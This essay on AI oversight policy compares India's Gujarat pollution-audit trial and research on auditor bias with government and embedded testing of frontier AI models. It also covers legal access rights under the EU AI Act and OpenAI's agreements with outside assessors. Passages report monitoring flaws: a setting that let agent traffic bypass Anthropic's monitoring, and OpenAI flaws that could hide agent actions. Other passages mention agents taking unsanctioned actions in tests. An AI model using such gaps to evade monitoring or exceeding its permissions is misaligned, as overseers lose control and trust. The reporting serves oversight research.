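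In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for not stopping industry from dumping waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court then required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

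Under the system's safeguards, the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements. Plants could also shop around for a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

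### The trial

The researchers worked with the board and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly selected 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Pay.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
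- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- **Accuracy bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

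To detect false reports under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the ordinary plants near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors. They could then compare each auditor's figure with the college's reading of the same pollutant at the same place. Emissions vary from day to day, so two accurate readings can differ, but chance alone should make the auditor's figure higher than the college's about as often as lower.

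Auditors at the ordinary plants mostly erred by underreporting pollution. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, they reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors also placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, at between 75 and 100 percent of it, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

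Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 28.8 percentage points higher in the ordinary auditors' reports than in the colleges' findings. Under the reformed system, the gap was 5.4 points, about 80 percent smaller.

Plants knew when the auditors were coming but not when the colleges were, so a plant could have run its filters properly on audit day and an honest auditor would have recorded unusually clean air. But plants could do this under both systems, so it doesn't explain why the gap shrank. It also doesn't readily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

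To check whether the reformed scheme had attracted better auditors, Duflo and colleagues compared the reports of firms that worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second). These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new terms, so the terms evidently changed what the same firm was willing to report.

### Whether the plants polluted less

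About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from their average). Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this, because the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from accurate reports. Closure warnings and orders to cut off power made up less than 10 percent of the board's actions when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but over 70 percent when it emitted more than ten times the limit.

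The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including those plants' earlier violations.

### Which part of the reform worked

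The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central pay and repeat checks, because the researchers introduced them together. The bonuses began a year later, and pollution figures in the reformed group's audit reports rose sharply at that point. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so the comparison isn't randomised.

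Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. Even with checks, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them.

The board adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network whose members ran the trial, presents this as a scale-up. But according to 3ie, which helped fund the trial, the board still had not introduced on-site repeat checks in 2019, and officials gave no reason. The trial's 80 percent fall in false reporting is therefore a poor guide to how well the permanent system works.

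### Auditors who mean to be fair

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, the psychologist Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial, even if they want to. This failing is less deliberate than inventing a pollution reading.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five hypothetical cases in which American accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. They then decided whether the company's accounts complied with the rules, which shouldn't depend on who had hired them.

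Auditors working for the company approved its accounts in 29 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for those working for an investor. The two groups' own estimates of the correct figures differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The shift is modest, but a few words in a questionnaire were enough to produce it. The participants were also unusually wary. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form had told them the study was about bias. Real clients might influence auditors more. But unlike these participants, who risked nothing, real auditors can be sued for a bad judgement.

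### Paying people to be accurate

Two further experiments tested whether people could put a client's interests aside when paid to be accurate. Each had 112 participants, who were paid volunteers, not auditors. They worked in groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a fictional company. The advisers gave their clients advice, then privately told the researchers what they thought the company was really worth. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors.

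| What the researchers varied | Average private valuation by sellers' advisers | By buyers' advisers |
|---|---|---|
| How the advisers were paid | $17.6 million | $9.8 million |
| How well advisers knew their clients | $16.5 million | $11.3 million |

The bias persisted in both experiments, even though the advisers had an incentive to be accurate. They knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. In the experiment on pay, sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuations by an average of $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered their valuations by $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups' valuations.

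The type of payment made no significant difference to these private valuations, even when clients could reward their advisers with future business. Whether advisers had chatted with their clients beforehand or never met them also made no significant difference. These results are weak evidence that money and friendship don't matter, because each experiment divided 56 advisers among six groups, so only a large effect would have been statistically significant.

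Three dollars is also a small reward. In Gujarat, the gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees per audit, more than a third of the average fee, and bonuses that large may well have worked. But a bias that auditors underestimate is harder to remove than a deliberate falsehood, which they can correct as soon as they no longer profit from it.

Other experiments with professionals suggest that the bias depends on circumstances. In *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, experienced Big Four auditors were more lenient towards aggressive accounting when they used a checklist, and the effect was stronger when a company's management had hired them than when an independent audit committee had. Guiral and Rodgers report that expertise reduced European auditors' unconscious bias in judging whether a company could stay in business. Age and years of experience made no difference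 in Moore and colleagues' study, so skill at the task may protect auditors from bias better than long service does.

### From factory audits to AI tests

Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so one part of the Gujarat reform is already in place. But developers still decide whether the testers see their next model, which gives them some of the power that plants had over their auditors.

| In Gujarat | In government AI testing |
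|---|---|
| Plants had to accept the auditor assigned to them | No equivalent; a developer can decline |
| A central pool paid the auditors | Already in place |
| The fee covered the cost of a full audit | Partial; public money pays the staff, but the developer may allow too little time |
| Colleges repeated a random sample of readings | Partial; outsiders can test a released model, but seldom the helpful-only version |
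| Auditors earned bonuses for accuracy | No close equivalent, because nobody has an agreed true result to compare with |
| The regulator could punish heavy polluters | No equivalent at either testing office |

The most important difference from Gujarat is that AISI can't make a developer accept an auditor. The Gujarat plants couldn't get rid of an auditor for writing a harsh report. AISI could assign its staff to developers at random, which might prevent some friendships from forming, but a developer could still deny the whole office access.

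Repeat checks would also be harder to interpret in AI testing. Auditors and colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same methods, whereas the result of an AI test depends heavily on the tester's skill and time. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first may have been lenient or just less inventive. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal that might help, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes what is being measured and checks whether the inspector reports the change. For an AI model, this would mean planting a known weakness. The developer would have to cooperate, and a tester who missed the weakness might still have been trying hard.

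In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the board could cut off their electricity. AISI and CAISI have no such power, so even perfectly accurate reports from them might have less effect than the reports in Gujarat did.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The Gujarat auditors ran businesses, and skipping measurements saved them money. Government testers gain nothing comparable by inventing a result, and AISI has published findings that were presumably unwelcome to developers. Since there is much less fabrication to remove, a similar reform of AI testing would probably have a much smaller effect than in Gujarat, where false reporting fell by 80 percent.

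About 42 audit firms took part in the trial's first year, and under the old system a lenient firm could take clients from a strict one. AISI has no domestic rival of that kind, although a developer can favour an American tester over a British one or turn to private assessors. But whereas an auditor who lost one factory could look for another, a testing office that lost access to one developer would lose a large part of its work, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

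The laboratory volunteers had also acted as advocates before the researchers asked them to be impartial, whereas AI testers don't normally argue a developer's case. CAISI comes closest to this double role because it is also industry's main contact in Washington. These results would be a reason for concern if the same employees did that work and assessed those companies' models. It would be safer to give the two jobs to different people.

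The experiments have even less to say about the intelligence committees, because agencies neither choose nor pay the members.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that auditors' reports can depend on who controls their work, and that better terms can make the same auditors more truthful. The laboratory studies give reason to expect some bias even in people who believe they are being fair. Together, these studies make it plausible that developers' control over access softens some AI test reports, but they can't show whether or how often this has happened.

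Researchers could test this directly by adapting the study of Big Four auditors. They could show government testers the same records of a model's behaviour, tell a random half that the developer was about to decide on their access to its next model, and ask everyone which findings they would publish. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough testers. With 130 auditors, Moore and colleagues could only just distinguish 29 percent from 21 percent, and AISI and CAISI together may not have many more than 130 technical staff.

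## Legal access rights and independent technical staff

A law can give testers a right to see models, so that a harsh report no longer puts their access at risk. But testers also need the skill to use that right and enough independence to report what they find. Britain and the Netherlands have tried different combinations of legal rights and technical help in overseeing their intelligence services. In AI, the European Union has legislated a right of access, while American developers have begun to let private testers into their offices under contract.

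### Two British overseers and a Dutch one

The Justice and Security Act 2013 strengthened the right of Britain's ISC to obtain documents, which allows a rough comparison of its work before and after. Its second inquiry into rendition found far more than its first. In March 2015 it also revealed that the agencies held bulk personal datasets, large files about people who were mostly of no interest to them. The new law doesn't fully explain these findings, since a court case and Edward Snowden's leaks had by then given the committee a good idea of where to look. Ministers could still refuse it witnesses, and it was later short of staff.

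The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises surveillance, has stronger powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, agency staff must give him any documents and information he requires, and he can demand access to their computer systems. He must also maintain a Technology Advisory Panel, whose members have the same right to information. The panel advises him on how new technology affects surveillance and how agencies could intrude less on people's privacy. Its first chairman was the statistician Bernard Silverman, a former chief scientific adviser to the Home Office.

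In February 2019 MI5 told the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it might not be following the legal safeguards for data in one of its computer systems. Fulford sent in inspectors and concluded within weeks that MI5 had held and handled the data unlawfully. MI5's warrants also needed approval from Fulford and his fellow judges, so he could make further approvals depend on MI5 fixing the problems. The ISC has no comparable power.

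However, senior people at MI5 had known about the problem for about a year before they told Fulford, and a tribunal later traced the failings back to late 2014. The judges had meanwhile approved warrants on the assumption that MI5 was following the rules. Fulford could have demanded the relevant documents at any time, but he didn't know there was a problem.

The Dutch intelligence act of 2017 gives the country's review committee, the CTIVD, direct access to the data of the civilian and military services, and the committee's staff include IT specialists. In 2020 it reported that the services had unlawfully kept some bulk datasets obtained by hacking, by declaring entire sets relevant. Ministers disagreed, and the services kept the data because the committee's findings in such reviews weren't binding. Its rulings on complaints were binding, however, and in June 2022 it ordered the services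 to delete five datasets after a complaint by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom.

Direct access helps when a service stays silent, as MI5 did, but the Dutch committee still needed a different legal power to get anything deleted. Overseers who work on a service's own computers can also leave a record of what they looked at, as the Senate's staff discovered at the CIA.

### The European Commission's powers

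The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to examine general-purpose AI models. The Commission has been able to enforce the following powers since August 2026:

- **Article 91** lets it demand the documentation that developers must keep, plus any other information it needs to check whether they are following the act.
- **Article 92** lets its AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.
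- **Article 93** lets it require a developer to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

Because the Commission has the right to appoint experts, a developer can't choose its own examiner. This restriction was also central to the Gujarat trial. The Commission can draw these experts from a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation.

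Article 92 is poorly suited to routine testing before release. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and the Commission must give reasons for demanding access. A developer could release its model long before this process ended. The act does at least require developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk.

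The Commission is not publicly known to have forced a developer to provide access to a model under Article 92, or to have appointed experts to examine one. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, finally began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 about five weeks after the powers became enforceable. The threat of fines may have helped, but the timing is weak evidence that the law works, because the US had also eased its export controls by then and the powers belong to the Commission rather than ENISA.

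### Audits in Illinois

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues' September 2026 paper on embedded assessments). The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires each developer to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

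This is a right to have someone check the company's compliance, and it doesn't give a government tester early access to a model. A developer might pass the audit by faithfully following an unambitious framework. And because the developer hires the auditor, it may look for a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections against this. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and people moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They warn that changes to an AI system can make some audit conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so even a good annual audit would leave long gaps.

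California's SB 53 requires less. Developers must send a state office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This duty doesn't let officials check those assessments.

### Britain's debate over a testing law

On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended Britain's voluntary system in evidence to Parliament. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he said that AISI already received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But he said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

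Narayan's defence was reasonable in July, because if companies were already handing over their models, a law might have added legal work and delay without much more access. But less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, and Narayan had no legal power to object.

A British testing law might not have changed that. Countries usually regulate foreign companies through what they sell locally, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A law would be more useful for models that British customers can buy, because the government could make access for AISI a condition of selling them.

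Parliament would also have to define what developers must provide. eWEEK points out that a requirement could cover only the underlying model, or also an AI agent with tools, passwords and network access. Agents took the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, so a law limited to the underlying model would miss much of the danger. A law that left out the helpful-only version would create the partial right described in the worked example.

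### Testers inside the company

An embedded assessment places outside testers in a developer's offices, with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues want these testers to have the same access as employees who do similar work. If the developer refuses a request, it should give the testers a specific reason.

They also recommend that the testers stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not a finding it merely disliked. The testers would say whether any removal mattered to their conclusions. Serious problems that the developer didn't fix would go to its board or another oversight body, and perhaps later to a government.

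The early trials found things that testers working through an API would probably have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found that changing one software setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring altogether. METR called such flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

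METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked the patches.

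OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They accepted these limits, which were tighter than in some earlier evaluations, in return for unusually deep access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

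| Organisation | What it will examine | Length | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | – | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
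| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | It can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | – | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms go well beyond API access. Apollo, for example, can examine training data, code and intermediate versions of models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes as essential Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A year earlier, no published testing agreement with AISI or CAISI gave anyone outside OpenAI that access to its training.

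The assessors still have far less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest names.

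The approved list seems the most damaging restriction, because it weakens the main advantage of working on site. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell visitors things informally that they haven't raised with management. An employee is less likely to do so if the company must hear about the conversation first. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, which could make their former colleagues even more cautious. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the three researchers all regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have their own dispute with the company, but they also know how it deals with outside testers.

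Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic. Background checks are normal for people who will see valuable secrets, and the approval is a problem only if OpenAI uses it to exclude assessors who might be tough.

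### Payment, termination and control of the findings

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that developers give it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out general terms for outside assessors. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, these terms offer assessors money or subsidised computing that doesn't depend on the results. That prevents OpenAI from paying for a good report, but an assessor may still want the next contract.

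Goodfire could have larger sums at stake. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. thezvi thinks Goodfire's part of the programme looks like contract work, which seems fair because the work's main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Such work may make models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

OpenAI entered all four agreements voluntarily and doesn't have to extend any of them. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access. METR's second assessment depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce and METR may therefore be writing up their first findings while hoping for more access, much like the testing office in the worked example.

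Charnock and colleagues mention an even stronger form of control, a clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication. They suggest it could make companies more willing to take part. It could also distort what the public sees. Suppose four of ten assessments produce harsh findings and developers withdraw from two of those four. Two of the eight published reports would then be harsh, or 25 percent instead of 40 percent.

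Who controls the testers' notes depends mostly on whose computers they use. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the researchers worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. This protects the company's secrets, but it also gives OpenAI a way to read the researchers' unfinished work, as the CIA had with the Senate's staff.

Apollo's terms on publication are more precise than those of the summer pilot. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, which could make it hard for outsiders to check the reasoning, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes.

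Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. AISI and CAISI could ask for the same right, so that readers would at least know where a report was weak.

### Objections to a legal right

The case for trust described earlier implies that a company under legal compulsion will volunteer little, and MI5's delay in telling Fulford about its data supports this. But a developer that can't exclude a tester still has some reason to help, because an unhelpful answer may bring a formal demand. The voluntary arrangements have been legalistic too. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, says he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access even after Altman's promise.

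Access rights are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere that put a model on the European market, but a developer can keep a model out of Europe or use it only internally. Its own government may also object. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model and the EU threatened to fine it for doing so, the company might leave the European market. Fines would then have no effect, however large, and European customers would lose the product.

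Any deep access raises serious security concerns, but testing on the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft because the most sensitive material never has to leave. According to CNA, companies also worry that embedded testers could take secrets to competitors. The law could impose a waiting period, as it does for certain senior American bank examiners, who must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strict enough rules, a tester might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

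Security affects where and how testers should work more than whether they should have a right to be there. American nuclear plants also hold sensitive information, and each must accommodate at least two resident government inspectors.

### What staff can add to a right

A right to information is of little use to people who don't know what to request. The ISC has had a legal right to information, but too few staff to make full use of it. AISI has skilled staff but no legal right to access models. The EU's power to appoint experts could help the Commission avoid the ISC's staff shortage, but only if it can find enough experts who don't work for developers.

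Even with a legal right to see every transcript, a team of skilled investigators can be too small to read them all in the time available. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

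The remedies address different causes of weak oversight:

| Problem | Legal right of access | More technical staff | Embedded testers under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses access | Solves it where the law reaches | No effect | Solved only while the developer agrees |
| Testers don't know what to ask for | Helps if it includes direct access to systems | Helps most | Helps if they can talk freely to employees |
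| Testers fear losing the next model | Removes most of the reason | No effect | Remains |
| Testers grow close to the company or hope to work there | No effect | Needs rotation and waiting periods | Could get worse |
| The government tells testers not to publish | No effect unless the law also protects publication | No effect | Private testers are less exposed |

Charnock and colleagues recognise that long stays inside a company could weaken testers' independence, and suggest that co-workers based elsewhere review the findings. That seems sensible given what happened to the New York Fed's bank examiners. It would also work for AISI, where staff with no role in a test could read the report before the developer sees it.

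The White House's instruction would have silenced CAISI just as well if CAISI had held a legal right of access to every model in America. To prevent that kind of silence, a law would have to protect what testers publish and give them the job protection that Collin Burns lacked at CAISI. Britain has done some of this for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must report every year, and the government must lay the report before Parliament, although the prime minister can leave out damaging passages. Ministers can't remove the commissioner before his term ends unless both Houses vote for it, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.
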